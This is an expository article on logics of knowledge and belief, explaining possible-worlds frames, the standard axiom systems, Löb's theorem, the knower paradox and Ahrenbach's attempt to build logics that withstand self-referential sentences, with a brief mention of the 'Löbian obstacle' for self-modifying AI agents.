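# Logics of knowledge and belief that avoid Löb's obstacle

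## Axioms for knowledge and belief

Epistemic logic is the logic of knowledge, and doxastic logic is the logic of belief. Both add to ordinary logic a symbol for what an agent knows or believes. Logicians then ask which general principles that symbol should obey. For instance, they ask whether an agent can know something false, and whether anyone who knows something also knows that she knows it. Georg Henrik von Wright started the formal study in 1951, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), and Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) is its founding text. Economists now use these logics to model players who reason about each other's reasoning, and computer scientists use them to model networks in which each machine has only part of the information.

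The standard axioms for knowledge and belief contradict one another if the agent can think about sentences such as "I do not believe this sentence". The best-known derivation of the contradiction uses Löb's theorem, a 1955 result about what a mathematical system can prove about its own proofs. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), Seth Ahrenbach tries to block this derivation by relaxing some axioms. He also wants the agent to believe things roughly the way a person does. Whether he can do both depends on what each axiom requires.

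### Worlds and arrows

Kφ means "the agent knows φ" and Bφ means "the agent believes φ". Here φ can be any sentence, including one that contains K or B, so BBφ means that the agent believes that it believes φ. The symbols ¬, → and ↔ mean "not", "if … then" and "if and only if", as usual.

Logicians use possible worlds to define when such sentences are true. At each world, every basic statement under discussion is either true or false. Arrows lead from each world to the worlds that the agent considers possible there. Bφ is true at a world exactly when φ is true at every world its arrows reach. Kφ works the same way with a separate set of arrows. The worlds and arrows make up a *frame*, which leaves open which basic statements are true at each world.

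The Stanford Encyclopedia explains this with a woman called Zoe, who can hear a yard but cannot see it. A small change to her story gives an example for belief. Zoe hears clucking and concludes that there is a hen in her yard. In fact the clucking comes from next door and the yard is empty. She has no idea whether there is a dog, since this dog never barks. Three worlds are enough:

- World 1, the actual one: no hen, no dog.
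- World 2: a hen and a dog.
- World 3: a hen, no dog.

From each of the three worlds, arrows lead only to worlds 2 and 3, the worlds that Zoe considers possible. There is a hen at both, so at world 1 she believes that there is a hen, and she is wrong. There is a dog at world 2 but not at world 3, so she believes neither that there is a dog nor that there isn't. The arrows from worlds 2 and 3 also lead only to worlds with a hen, so "Zoe believes there is a hen" is true at both. At world 1, she therefore believes that she believes it.

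Suppose instead that the only arrow out of world 3 leads to world 1. Zoe still believes at world 1 that there is a hen, but at world 3 she no longer does, and from world 1 she considers world 3 possible. So at world 1 she believes that there is a hen without believing that she believes it. In these logics, how well an agent knows its own beliefs depends entirely on where the arrows go.

### Six principles

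Most of the debate over knowledge and belief concerns six principles. The table gives each one for the operator it most often applies to. Distribution, necessitation and the two introspection axioms have versions for both K and B.

| Principle | Form | Plain reading | Condition on the frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | B(φ→ψ) → (Bφ→Bψ) | An agent that believes "if φ then ψ", and believes φ, also believes ψ | None |
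| Necessitation | From a proof of φ, infer Bφ | The agent believes whatever the logic proves | None |
| Truth axiom | Kφ → φ | Whatever the agent knows is true | Reflexive: every world has an arrow to itself |
| Consistency axiom | Bφ → ¬B¬φ | The agent never believes both a sentence and its negation | Serial: every world has at least one arrow out |
| Positive introspection | Bφ → BBφ | An agent that believes φ believes that it believes φ | Transitive: if arrows lead from x to y and from y to z, one leads from x to z |
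| Negative introspection | ¬Bφ → B¬Bφ | An agent that does not believe φ believes that it does not | Euclidean: if arrows lead from x to y and from x to z, one leads from y to z |

An axiom holds on a frame, whatever the facts at its worlds, if and only if the arrows meet the axiom's frame condition. Zoe's original frame is serial, transitive and Euclidean. It isn't reflexive, since world 1 has no arrow to itself, which is why she can be wrong about the hen. The redrawn frame has arrows from world 1 to world 3 and from world 3 back to world 1, but still none from world 1 to itself. So it isn't transitive, and positive introspection fails on it.

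At a world with no arrows out, every sentence counts as true at all the worlds the agent considers possible, because there are none. The agent therefore believes everything, including contradictions. Seriality prevents this by requiring at least one arrow out of every world. The truth axiom is stronger, since it requires an arrow from every world to itself. An agent whose knowledge is always true therefore never knows two things that contradict each other.

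Distribution and necessitation have no entry in the last column because they hold on every frame. If "if φ then ψ" and φ are both true at every world the arrows reach, then so is ψ. And if the logic proves φ, then φ is true at every world, and in particular at those. Anyone who models belief with worlds and arrows has accepted both principles before choosing a single axiom. (Logicians call a logic with these two properties *normal*.)

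Necessitation applies only to formulas that the logic can prove without further assumptions. It therefore differs from φ → Bφ, which would mean that the agent believes every truth. The rule still makes agents know all valid formulas, meaning those true at every world of every model in the class under study (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, 2015). In *Forever Undecided* (1987), Raymond Smullyan notes that a reasoner who sooner or later believes every tautology would have to be immortal, because there are infinitely many of them, but he makes the assumption anyway.

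### The standard systems

Different selections from the table give different logics. The names are historical and explain little.

**S5**, the most common logic of knowledge, has distribution, necessitation, the truth axiom and negative introspection. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues motivate it by reading an arrow as "the agent cannot tell these two worlds apart". On that reading the arrows must run both ways, and every world must have one to itself. Positive introspection is not on the list because S5 proves it:

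1. Kφ → ¬K¬Kφ. This is the truth axiom for the sentence ¬Kφ, turned round.
2. ¬K¬Kφ → K¬K¬Kφ. This is negative introspection, again for the sentence ¬Kφ.
3. K¬K¬Kφ → KKφ. Negative introspection turned round is ¬K¬Kφ → Kφ, and necessitation and distribution let the agent draw the same inference.

Chaining the three lines gives Kφ → KKφ. Removing positive introspection alone therefore does not weaken S5; one must also remove negative introspection or the truth axiom.

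**S4**, the logic usually credited to Hintikka, keeps the truth axiom and positive introspection but drops negative introspection. Hintikka argued that when an agent knows only a little, a situation in which it has learned more is possible, but not the reverse, because the agent then knows too much for the earlier situation to be possible. The arrows between the situations therefore run only one way, whereas negative introspection, combined with the truth axiom, would require them to run both ways. Calling his logic S4 is slightly anachronistic, since he worked with his own kind of partial worlds instead of frames. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls S4 only the closest candidate for his account of knowledge.

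**KD45** is the usual logic of belief. Because beliefs can be false, it replaces the truth axiom with the consistency axiom. It also has both kinds of introspection. Positive introspection must be a separate axiom here because the three-step proof above starts from the truth axiom.

A KD45 agent still trusts its own beliefs completely. For every sentence φ, it believes "if I believe φ, then φ is true", in symbols B(Bφ → φ). If it believes φ, it also believes everything that follows from φ, including that conditional. If it does not believe φ, then by negative introspection it believes that it does not, and the conditional follows because its "if" part is false. An outsider can see that Zoe is wrong about the hen, but however thoroughly she inspects her own mind, she is certain that if she believes there is a hen, there is one.

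**The Kraus–Lehmann system** combines knowledge and belief in one logic. Kraus and Lehmann (1988), in *Knowledge, belief and time*, proved it complete for a family of models and described a procedure for deciding which formulas are theorems. Knowledge obeys S5. Belief obeys distribution and the consistency axiom. Two further axioms link them: Kφ → Bφ, so the agent believes what it knows, and Bφ → KBφ, so the agent knows what it believes. Positive introspection for belief follows, since an agent that believes φ knows that it does and therefore believes that it does. Negative introspection for belief also follows, though the proof is slightly longer, so belief satisfies all the KD45 axioms.

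Together, these axioms imply BKφ → Kφ, meaning that an agent that believes it knows something does know it. Suppose the agent does not know φ. By negative introspection it knows that it does not know φ, so it believes that it does not know φ, and by the consistency axiom it cannot also believe that it knows φ. Real people can be wrong about what they know, as when someone is sure she knows where the car keys are but they are somewhere else. Adding the axiom Bφ → BKφ, under which anyone who believes something also believes she knows it, makes belief and knowledge equivalent, as Kraus and Lehmann themselves pointed out in 1986.

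Oddities of this kind are a reason to look for better axioms, and for a while people did. Guillaume Aucher recounts that Hintikka's book provoked years of argument over which principles hold, and that the argument faded in the 1980s when computer scientists took over the field for their own purposes. S5 works well enough for a network of machines, since the machines don't need to resemble people.

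### Believers and proof systems

The difficulty with self-reference entered the subject from mathematics. In his 1986 conference paper *Logicians who reason about themselves*, Smullyan drew "a complete parallelism" between a logician who believes sentences and a mathematical system that proves them. Reading Bφ as "the system proves φ" turns theorems about proof into theorems about belief.

*Forever Undecided* describes an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. A native tells a visitor, "You will never believe that I am a knight." Let k be the sentence "the native is a knight". The visitor accepts the rules of the island, so he believes k ↔ ¬Bk, which says that the native is a knight if and only if the visitor doesn't believe it. Suppose he comes to believe k. By positive introspection he believes that he believes k, but he also infers from the native's remark that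 he doesn't, so his beliefs are inconsistent. Suppose instead that he comes to believe ¬k. Then he believes the remark was false, and so believes that he believes k. Smullyan assumes that the visitor is never wrong about having a belief, so the visitor does believe k, as well as ¬k. A consistent visitor can therefore never believe either k or ¬k. This is Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, with the visitor in place of a system of arithmetic and k in place of the sentence "this sentence is not provable".

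So far, the visitor's beliefs involve no contradiction. He only has to stay undecided. But Smullyan's assumptions about him are weaker than those of KD45, because they do not include negative introspection.

When knowledge is read as provability in a mathematical system, the truth axiom becomes "whatever this system proves is true", which asserts the system's own soundness. No consistent system strong enough for arithmetic can prove this about itself in general. By Löb's theorem, if such a system proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true" for a sentence φ, it already proves φ. A system that proved this for every sentence would therefore prove every sentence, including false ones.

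This was a practical worry for some researchers. In a draft titled *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied an agent that approves the construction of other agents very similar to itself. Such an agent would want to prove that its successor's reasoning is sound before handing over to it. If both use the same proof system, the agent would have to prove the soundness of its own system, which Löb's theorem prevents. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this problem the "Löbian obstacle".

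Ahrenbach brought the term "Löb's obstacle", and the problem it names, back to epistemic logic. He argues that most people can follow a sentence like "If I know this sentence is true, then 1+1=2", so a logic of human knowledge must accommodate it. But S5, S4, KD45 and the Kraus–Lehmann system all combine the assumptions from which Löb's theorem follows with a requirement that knowledge be true or belief consistent. Earlier, researchers had grown wary of treating belief as a property of sentences, after Richard Montague showed how easily that leads to contradiction, and many preferred operators like K and B. Yet Perlis (1986), in *Self-Reference, Knowledge, Belief, and Modality*, had already argued that the operators are no safer once someone adds self-reference. Ahrenbach's contribution is to examine the standard systems one at a time and offer replacements.

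He requires two things of a replacement. The agent should be able to reason fully about its own beliefs, including self-referential ones. Its beliefs should also resemble a person's, in that its knowledge is true, it does not believe contradictions, and it can be wrong about what it knows. Arithmetic allows self-reference, but a person whose beliefs worked the same way could not believe that they were consistent without making them inconsistent. The standard logics of knowledge and belief let an agent trust itself without restriction, but only if it never encounters a sentence like the islander's.

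## How self-reference turns these axioms into contradictions

The islander's remark gives the visitor a sentence λ for which λ ↔ ¬Bλ, or "I do not believe this sentence". Logicians call λ a *Gödel sentence*. Löb's theorem uses a slightly more general kind, a *Löb sentence*, which is a sentence ψ with ψ ↔ (Bψ → φ), or "if I believe this sentence, then φ", where φ can be any sentence. A Gödel sentence is the special case in which φ is a contradiction, written ⊥, because "if I believe this sentence, then something impossible is true" means the same as "I do not believe this sentence".

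Suppose Zoe has neither seen nor heard a dog in her yard and has no idea whether one is there. She considers the sentence "if I believe this sentence, there is a dog in my yard". If she believed it, she would be aware of believing it, and she would conclude that there is a dog. She can accept this reasoning without believing the sentence. Now suppose she also trusts her beliefs about dogs, so she accepts "if I believe there is a dog in my yard, there is one". Then she can argue that if she believed the sentence, she would believe there is a dog, and so there would be one. This conclusion is the sentence she was considering. Having argued for it, she believes it, and therefore believes that there is a dog in her yard.

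Löb's theorem is the general form of this reasoning:

B(Bφ → φ) → Bφ

An agent that believes "if I believe φ, then φ is true" also believes φ. Smullyan called such agents modest because, as Ahrenbach explains, they are confident only in particular beliefs they have good reasons for, not in their beliefs generally.

### The proof of Löb's theorem

Let φ be any sentence and let ψ be its Löb sentence. The right-hand column gives the assumption behind each line.

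| Line | Formula | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (Bψ → φ) | Löb sentence |
| 2 | B(ψ → (Bψ → φ)) | Necessitation, on the left-to-right half of line 1 |
| 3 | Bψ → B(Bψ → φ) | Distribution, from line 2 |
| 4 | B(Bψ → φ) → (BBψ → Bφ) | Distribution |
| 5 | Bψ → BBψ | Positive introspection |
| 6 | Bψ → Bφ | Ordinary logic, from lines 3, 4 and 5 |
| 7 | B(Bφ → φ) → B(Bψ → φ) | Necessitation and distribution, from line 6 |
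| 8 | B(Bψ → φ) → Bψ | Necessitation and distribution, on the right-to-left half of line 1 |
| 9 | B(Bφ → φ) → Bφ | Ordinary logic, from lines 7, 8 and 6 |

Only line 7 takes some thought. By line 6, believing ψ leads to believing φ. So if believing φ guarantees that φ is true, believing ψ guarantees it too, or in symbols, (Bφ → φ) → (Bψ → φ). Because this is a theorem, the agent believes it by necessitation. By distribution, an agent that believes the "if" part then also believes the "then" part.

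The proof uses positive introspection once, in line 5. Without it, lines 3 and 4 give only Bψ → (BBψ → Bφ), meaning that an agent believes φ if it believes ψ and also believes that it believes ψ. The proof uses distribution and necessitation repeatedly, but never the truth axiom or the consistency axiom.

Ahrenbach's own derivation has twelve lines. He assumes B(Bφ → φ) and carries out most of the reasoning inside the agent's beliefs, but he relies on the same four things, which he calls the Löb Conditions: the Löb sentence, distribution, positive introspection and necessitation.

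Löb's theorem originally answered a question from Leon Henkin about arithmetical sentences that assert their own provability, the opposite of Gödel's. In terms of belief, such a sentence is an η with η ↔ Bη, "I believe this sentence". The agent must believe η, though it might seem free not to. The logic proves Bη → η, so the agent believes Bη → η, and by Löb's theorem it believes η. Since η is equivalent to Bη, η is true.

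### From Löb's theorem to a contradiction

If B means "this system of arithmetic proves", Löb's theorem is true and leads to no contradiction. A contradiction arises when the logic also guarantees that the agent is consistent.

An agent that believed ⊥ would believe everything that follows from it, which is every sentence, so it would break the consistency axiom. The logic can therefore prove that the agent does not believe ⊥. The rest takes four steps:

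1. B⊥ → ⊥. This is another way to write ¬B⊥.
2. B(B⊥ → ⊥), by necessitation.
3. B⊥, by Löb's theorem with ⊥ in place of φ.
4. ⊥, from steps 1 and 3.

Ahrenbach calls this the "Consistency Disaster" and compares it to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent system of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Step 3 alone might only describe an agent with contradictory beliefs, which real people sometimes have. But the logic also proves that the agent has no contradictory beliefs, so the logic contradicts itself and therefore proves every sentence.

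Smullyan's visitor avoided inconsistency by staying undecided about whether the native was a knight. Smullyan assumed that the visitor was consistent, but not that the visitor *believed* he was consistent. In KD45, consistency is an axiom, so by necessitation the agent believes it. A visitor with this belief can reason that he would become inconsistent if he ever believed the native is a knight, and since he believes he is consistent, he concludes that he will never believe it. That is what the native told him, so he concludes that the native is a knight, and this belief makes him inconsistent.

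This is compatible with the frames of the previous section. Zoe's original frame satisfies every axiom of KD45, and no contradiction is true at any of its worlds, but no sentence on that frame can behave as λ does. The arrows from all three worlds lead to the same two worlds, so Bλ is either true at all three or false at all three. If Bλ is true at all three, then λ ↔ ¬Bλ makes λ false everywhere, so Zoe does not believe it and Bλ is false. If Bλ is false at all three, then λ is true everywhere, so Zoe believes it and Bλ is true.

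Löb's theorem also fails on every serial frame. B⊥ is false at every world in such a frame, so B⊥ → ⊥ is true at every world, and the agent believes it at every world. If Löb's theorem held, the agent would also believe ⊥, but it doesn't. The standard logics are therefore consistent as they stand. They become contradictory when someone adds a self-referential sentence, and whether a logic of human belief has to contain such sentences is a separate question.

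### Four logics that crash

Ahrenbach says that a logic *crashes* if its axioms derive Löb's theorem for at least one operator whose arrows are serial or reflexive. Reflexive arrows are always serial, since a world with an arrow to itself has an arrow out, but he lists both for clarity. He then shows that a logic that crashes is unsound, by an argument much like the four steps above.

Read literally, this definition means that none of the standard logics crashes, because none derives Löb's theorem from its axioms alone. Ahrenbach assumes that the Löb sentence is available in all of them, on the ground that people can reason about such sentences. He then only has to check each logic for positive introspection and serial arrows, because all four have distribution and necessitation.

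Self-reference makes S4 and S5 inconsistent in the same way. The truth axiom gives Kφ → φ for every sentence φ, and by necessitation the agent knows it, so K(Kφ → φ). By Löb's theorem, the agent then knows φ. Since φ was arbitrary, the agent knows every sentence, and by the truth axiom every sentence is true, including both "There is a dog in Zoe's yard" and its negation. The only difference between the two cases is the source of positive introspection, which is an axiom of S4 but follows from negative introspection and the truth axiom in S5. Rejecting negative introspection, as Hintikka did, may give a better picture of human knowledge, but it doesn't prevent the contradiction.

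Self-reference produces two contradictions in the Kraus–Lehmann system, one about knowledge and one about belief. The S5 axioms for knowledge are enough to produce the first. The second relies on necessitation, positive introspection and consistency for belief. The agent knows, and therefore believes, whatever the logic proves, which gives necessitation for B. Positive introspection follows from Bφ → KBφ and Kφ → Bφ, and consistency is an axiom. None of this uses the truth axiom or negative introspection for K, so removing those two axioms to repair the knowledge operator would still leave the contradiction about belief.

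KD45 has positive introspection and consistency among its axioms, so the Consistency Disaster applies directly. Because of negative introspection, a KD45 agent also believes Bφ → φ for every sentence φ. Ahrenbach mentions that the same holds in the Kraus–Lehmann system. Call this property *self-trust*. In the dog example, we had to suppose that Zoe had self-trust about dogs, but a KD45 agent has it about everything. By Löb's theorem, the agent therefore believes every sentence, even without the consistency axiom. Removing that axiom would make the logic free of contradiction, but it could then describe only an agent that believed every sentence.

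### The knower paradox

A shorter argument derives a contradiction for knowledge without using Löb's theorem. David Kaplan and Richard Montague published the original version in 1960 and called it the Knower. In *Truth, Omniscience, and the Knower*, Grim describes it as a purified form of the surprise examination, the puzzle in which a teacher announces an exam for a day that the pupils will not know in advance. Montague later used a form of the paradox to argue against treating necessity and similar notions as properties of sentences.

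Gorbow (2023), in *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes*, gives exact statements of both results. Montague's theorem of 1963 is about arithmetic together with a predicate for "the agent knows that". If the predicate obeys the truth axiom and necessitation, the whole theory is inconsistent. (The 1960 version, which uses the sentence "I know that this sentence is false", gets by with less than full necessitation.) Arithmetic has only one job here, which is to supply a sentence λ with λ ↔ ¬Kλ, "I do not know this sentence". If a logic with the operator K contains such a sentence, the same steps work there:

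1. λ ↔ ¬Kλ. This is the Gödel sentence for knowledge.
2. Kλ → λ, by the truth axiom.
3. Kλ → ¬Kλ, from steps 1 and 2.
4. ¬Kλ, since anything that implies its own negation is false.
5. λ, from steps 1 and 4.
6. Kλ, by necessitation on step 5.

Steps 4 and 6 contradict each other. In words, suppose the agent knew the sentence "I do not know this sentence". Whatever the agent knows is true, so it would not know the sentence, which contradicts the supposition. The agent therefore does not know the sentence. That is what the sentence says, so the sentence is true. The agent can follow this proof too, so it knows the sentence.

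*Forever Undecided* sets a version of the paradox on the island of knights and knaves, where a native tells a logician that he will never know that the native is a knight. Smullyan adds that "correctly believe" works as well as "know", where believing something correctly means believing it and being right. The paradox therefore doesn't depend on anything else philosophers think knowledge requires, such as good evidence. But with this replacement, the native's remark is partly about its own truth, which brings it closer to the ancient liar paradox, "this sentence is false".

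Some philosophers object that the argument affects only an idealised knower, perhaps God, since no human being knows everything that a logic can prove. Schuster and Horsten (2022), in *On the pure logic of justified belief*, answer that the argument applies necessitation just once, to a sentence with a very short proof. An ordinary person can follow that proof, and many philosophy students have. The objection works against necessitation as a rule about all theorems, but to reject this single use of it, one would have to explain why somebody who has understood steps 1 to 5 still doesn't know the conclusion.

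The proof never uses distribution or either form of introspection. The logic T has only distribution, necessitation and the truth axiom for K, which makes it S4 without positive introspection. The proof of Löb's theorem fails in T at line 5, but T still becomes contradictory when the Gödel sentence is added. Because a contradictory logic proves every formula, including Löb's theorem, T strictly speaking does not avoid Löb's obstacle. But someone who checks T for the four Löb Conditions will find one missing and conclude that it is safe. Removing positive introspection, the obvious remedy for Löb's theorem, therefore does not remove the contradiction about knowledge.

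### Belief without the truth axiom

The knower paradox does not carry over to belief. Step 2 would become Bλ → λ, which nobody proposes as an axiom, because people believe false things. Deriving a contradiction about belief requires another principle in its place.

Richmond Thomason found such a replacement in 1980. He assumed distribution, consistency, positive introspection, belief in the axioms of logic, and self-trust, B(Bφ → φ). Self-trust is much weaker than the truth axiom, since it only requires the agent to believe that its beliefs are true. According to *A theorem concerning syntactical treatments of nonidealized belief* (Cross 2001), Thomason showed that a consistent ideal believer of this kind cannot believe the truth of Robinson's arithmetic, a very weak theory of numbers that is still strong enough to supply Gödel sentences.

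Thomason described his result as a paradox about idealised belief. Schuster and Horsten think it is really about *justified* belief, because someone who is mad enough can believe or fail to believe almost anything, and no axiom will hold for such a person. They take distribution, necessitation and consistency as a base and ask what one can add. Self-trust turns out to be too much even without positive introspection. Translated into the notation used here, their proof is as follows:

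1. λ ↔ ¬Bλ. This is the Gödel sentence for belief.
2. B(¬Bλ → λ), by necessitation on half of step 1.
3. B(Bλ → λ), by self-trust.
4. Bλ. The agent believes that λ is true if it believes λ, and also if it doesn't, so by necessitation and distribution it believes λ.
5. ¬λ, from steps 1 and 4.
6. B¬λ, by necessitation on step 5.

By steps 4 and 6 the agent believes both λ and ¬λ, which the consistency axiom forbids.

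Schuster and Horsten prove that self-trust, an agent's assumption that each of her beliefs is true, is untenable as a principle for every sentence, at least if the agent satisfies their base axioms. They acknowledge why the assumption is tempting. A sensible person knows that some of her beliefs are false, but she may still think each one true when she considers them one at a time, because her beliefs are on the whole a good guide.

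Self-trust follows from negative introspection using only distribution and necessitation. Negative introspection is therefore enough for a contradiction on Schuster and Horsten's base, even if the agent lacks positive introspection. Positive introspection is also enough, without assuming self-trust. The proof from positive introspection is essentially the reasoning of the visitor who believes that he is consistent, and it uses the same axioms as the Consistency Disaster.

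Knowledge and belief therefore lead to contradictions for different reasons. Knowledge does so because whatever the agent knows must be true and the agent can follow a short proof, regardless of how well it can introspect. Beliefs can be false, so the contradictions about belief arise from requiring the agent to be consistent and also either to be aware of what it does and does not believe or to be confident that it is right. A logic with both operators needs a remedy for each.

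The table lists what the arguments use. Every one of them also needs a self-referential sentence.

| Argument | Distribution | Necessitation | Introspection or self-trust | Truth or consistency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Löb's theorem | Yes | Yes | Positive introspection | Neither | B(Bφ → φ) → Bφ |
| Löb's theorem with consistency (KD45, Kraus–Lehmann belief) | Yes | Yes | Positive introspection | Consistency | Contradiction |
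| Löb's theorem with negative introspection (KD45 without the consistency axiom) | Yes | Yes | Positive and negative introspection | Neither | The agent believes every sentence |
| Löb's theorem with the truth axiom (S4, S5) | Yes | Yes | Positive introspection, which S5 derives | Truth | Contradiction |
| Gödel sentence for belief, with self-trust | Yes | Yes | Self-trust, or negative introspection, which implies it | Consistency | Contradiction |
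| Knower paradox | No | Yes, once | None | Truth | Contradiction |

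## Which self-referential sentences a logic has to admit

All of these contradictions need a self-referential sentence, and S5 and KD45, as logicians usually write them, contain none that would produce them. No formula can contain itself, because formulas are built from basic statements such as "there is a hen", and every use of ¬, → or B makes a longer formula out of shorter ones. But a Gödel sentence only has to be *equivalent* to a formula that contains it, which the grammar allows. S5 still has no such sentence, because it is consistent, and the knower paradox would make it contradictory if it proved λ ↔ ¬Kλ for some formula λ. The Consistency Disaster rules out Gödel sentences in KD45 in the same way.

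With other axioms, the same notation does produce self-referential sentences. The logic GL describes what arithmetic can prove about its own proofs. It has distribution, necessitation and Löb's theorem, but neither the truth axiom nor the consistency axiom. De Vos, Verbrugge and Kooi (2023) point out in *Solutions to the Knower Paradox in the Light of Haack's Criteria* that "I do not believe a contradiction" is a Gödel sentence in GL. Written with B, their equivalence is ¬B⊥ ↔ ¬B¬B⊥, so the agent is consistent if and only if it does not believe that it is. An agent that believes ⊥ believes everything, including its own consistency, and by Löb's theorem, an agent that believes in its own consistency believes ⊥. In S5 and KD45, someone has to add the Gödel sentence separately.

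### Belief as a predicate

Logicians usually introduce self-reference by changing what B applies to. In the standard logics, B is an *operator*, which goes in front of a sentence as "not" does. It can instead be a *predicate*, which applies to a named thing as "is green" does. Here the named things are sentences, so "Zoe believes that there is a hen" becomes "the sentence 'there is a hen' is one of Zoe's beliefs".

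Expressing knowledge and belief with a predicate instead of an operator makes it possible to generalise about beliefs. Bolander (2003), in *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection*, gives the example of a robot that stacks blocks and stores sentences about where each block is. If someone adds a striped block and asks the robot to move it, the robot ought to notice that it knows nothing about this block and ask where it is. With an operator, it can work through particular facts, such as that it doesn't know that the striped block is on the floor, or that it is on the white block. With a predicate, it can know the general fact that no sentence about the striped block is among the things it knows. "Some of my beliefs are false" and "Alice knows at least as much about skiing as I do" also need a predicate, at least in the languages Bolander considers.

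Schuster and Horsten take this as a reason to prefer predicates. Epistemology looks for principles that hold for all beliefs, and they think it would be "a dereliction of duty" to exclude self-referential ones from the start. Using an operator hides the problem by making the language too weak to express it.

A predicate needs names for sentences, and numbers can serve as names. Gödel showed how to give each sentence its own code number, so that a theory of numbers can also describe sentences. With ⌜S⌝ for the code number of S, the *diagonal lemma* states:

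For every formula P(y) whose only free variable is y, there is a sentence S such that arithmetic proves S ↔ P(⌜S⌝).

If P(y) is "the agent does not believe the sentence with number y", then S is a Gödel sentence. To build it, imagine a numbered catalogue of all formulas with one free variable, and suppose that formula 71 is:

*The agent does not believe the sentence that results from putting the number y for the variable in formula y.*

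Now put 71 for y:

*The agent does not believe the sentence that results from putting the number 71 for the variable in formula 71.*

The second sentence above is the result of putting 71 for the variable in formula 71. It therefore means that the agent does not believe that very sentence, though it never uses the words "this sentence". Real code numbers are enormous, but putting one into a formula is still a calculation that even Robinson's weak arithmetic can carry out. So λ ↔ ¬Bλ is a theorem, and necessitation applies to it. The same construction produces a Löb sentence when it starts with "if the agent believes the sentence that results …, then φ".

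A logic that treats belief as a predicate and lets the agent do arithmetic therefore contains every Gödel and Löb sentence. Removing the arithmetic does not remove all self-reference. Bolander builds a self-referential sentence from a description D that fits only the sentence "the agent knows no sentence that is D". For instance, D could be "written on the blackboard", if that sentence is the only one on the board.

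No logic can prove what is on a blackboard, so the equivalence isn't a theorem here. But if knowledge obeys distribution, necessitation and the truth axiom, the logic still proves something absurd, that the agent does not know what is on the board even if it is looking straight at it. If the sentence stands alone on the board, then the agent does not know the sentence, by the reasoning of the knower paradox, and so the sentence is true. The agent can follow this reasoning, so if it knew what was on the board, it would also know the sentence. Since it doesn't know the sentence, it doesn't know what is on the board.

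### Common knowledge

Ahrenbach has a second argument for admitting self-referential sentences, which is that logicians already have. A group has common knowledge of φ if everybody knows φ, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end. Game theorists rely on the notion when they assume that the players know the rules and know that the others know them. Instead of an endless list, logicians often write one equivalence:

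C ↔ (φ ∧ EC)

Here E means "everybody in the group knows". Ahrenbach reads C as "φ, and everybody knows this sentence" and calls it "a straightforwardly reflective sentence". He sees no good reason to exclude the Löb sentence from S5 if C is acceptable there.

The sentence C differs from Gödel and Löb sentences in that it occurs *positively* in its own definition, meaning that if C were true at more worlds, the right-hand side would not become true at fewer. In a Gödel sentence, λ occurs *negatively*, since it stands under a "not". So does ψ in a Löb sentence, because "Bψ → φ" amounts to "either not Bψ, or φ".

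A positive definition always has a solution. To find one on any frame, we start with C true at every world, so φ ∧ EC is true exactly where φ is. We then make C true only at those worlds, so φ ∧ EC is true where φ is true and everybody knows φ. Each further round adds another layer of "everybody knows", and because C occurs positively, a round can remove worlds but never bring one back. On a finite frame, the rounds eventually stop removing worlds, and the two sides of the equivalence then agree. On an infinite frame, the worlds that no round removes form a solution. Since C can be interpreted this way on every S5 frame, adding it to S5 cannot cause a contradiction.

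On a serial frame, the same procedure never settles on a value for a Gödel sentence λ, because the rounds alternate between making λ true everywhere and making it false everywhere.

The equivalence for C is easy to satisfy. On a serial frame it holds even if C is false at every world, so logicians have to specify that they mean the solution with the most worlds in it. The Henkin sentence η ↔ Bη, "I believe this sentence", is just as easy to satisfy, since it can be true everywhere or, on a serial frame, false everywhere. Common knowledge is thus a reason to accept positive self-reference, but not the negative kind used in Löb's theorem. Ahrenbach's only argument for accepting the negative kind is his first, that people can reason about such sentences.

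### A test on frames

We can therefore test any self-referential sentence against any frame by checking whether the sentence can be assigned a truth value at each world so that its equivalence holds at all of them. If no assignment works, an agent described by the frame cannot have the sentence in its language.

For knowledge, no reflexive frame passes the test for λ ↔ ¬Kλ. Suppose λ is false at some world. Then Kλ is true there, so λ is true at every world the arrows reach from it. Because the frame is reflexive, these include the world itself, which contradicts the assumption that λ is false there. So λ must be true at every world. But then Kλ is also true at every world, which makes λ false. This argument covers T, S4 and S5, because all their frames are reflexive.

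Belief is less restrictive. In a model with two worlds, each with a single arrow to the other, the agent believes λ at one world exactly when λ is true at the other. If λ is true at world 1 and false at world 2, then λ ↔ ¬Bλ holds at both. The frame is serial, so the agent is consistent, and it isn't transitive, so the agent lacks positive introspection. This model looks like what Ahrenbach needs.

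Now take a sentence μ with μ ↔ ¬BBμ, "I do not believe that I believe this sentence". Two steps along the arrows from world 1 lead back to world 1, so BBμ is true there exactly when μ is. The equivalence would then make μ true at world 1 if and only if it was false there. The diagonal lemma gives μ as well as λ, so an agent that has λ also has μ, and this frame cannot describe that agent.

An endless chain of worlds, each with an arrow only to the next, can accommodate both λ and μ. Along the chain, λ alternates between true and false, while μ is true at two worlds, false at the next two, and so on.

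| Frame | η ↔ Bη | λ ↔ ¬Bλ | μ ↔ ¬BBμ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One world with an arrow to itself | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Two worlds with arrows only to each other | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Endless chain | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Showing that a logic is safe requires a model in which every self-referential sentence available to the agent gets a truth value. A frame that handles only one such sentence isn't enough. A single failed frame doesn't refute the logic, because other frames may do better.

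To show that Löb's theorem fails in one of his replacement logics, Ahrenbach draws a world w with an arrow to a world v. The only arrow from v leads back to v, where a statement p is false. The agent therefore does not believe p at v, so "if I believe p, then p is true" holds there. At w, the agent therefore believes this conditional but does not believe p, contrary to Löb's theorem.

This is correct for the plain language, without self-reference. But at v, Bλ is true exactly when λ is, so λ ↔ ¬Bλ cannot hold there. The agent in the drawing avoids Löb's theorem because it has no Löb sentences. KD45 has countermodels of this sort too, since Löb's theorem fails on every serial frame. Ahrenbach rightly doesn't accept them as proof that KD45 is safe for a reflective agent, so his own logics need better evidence too.

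### Levels of knowledge

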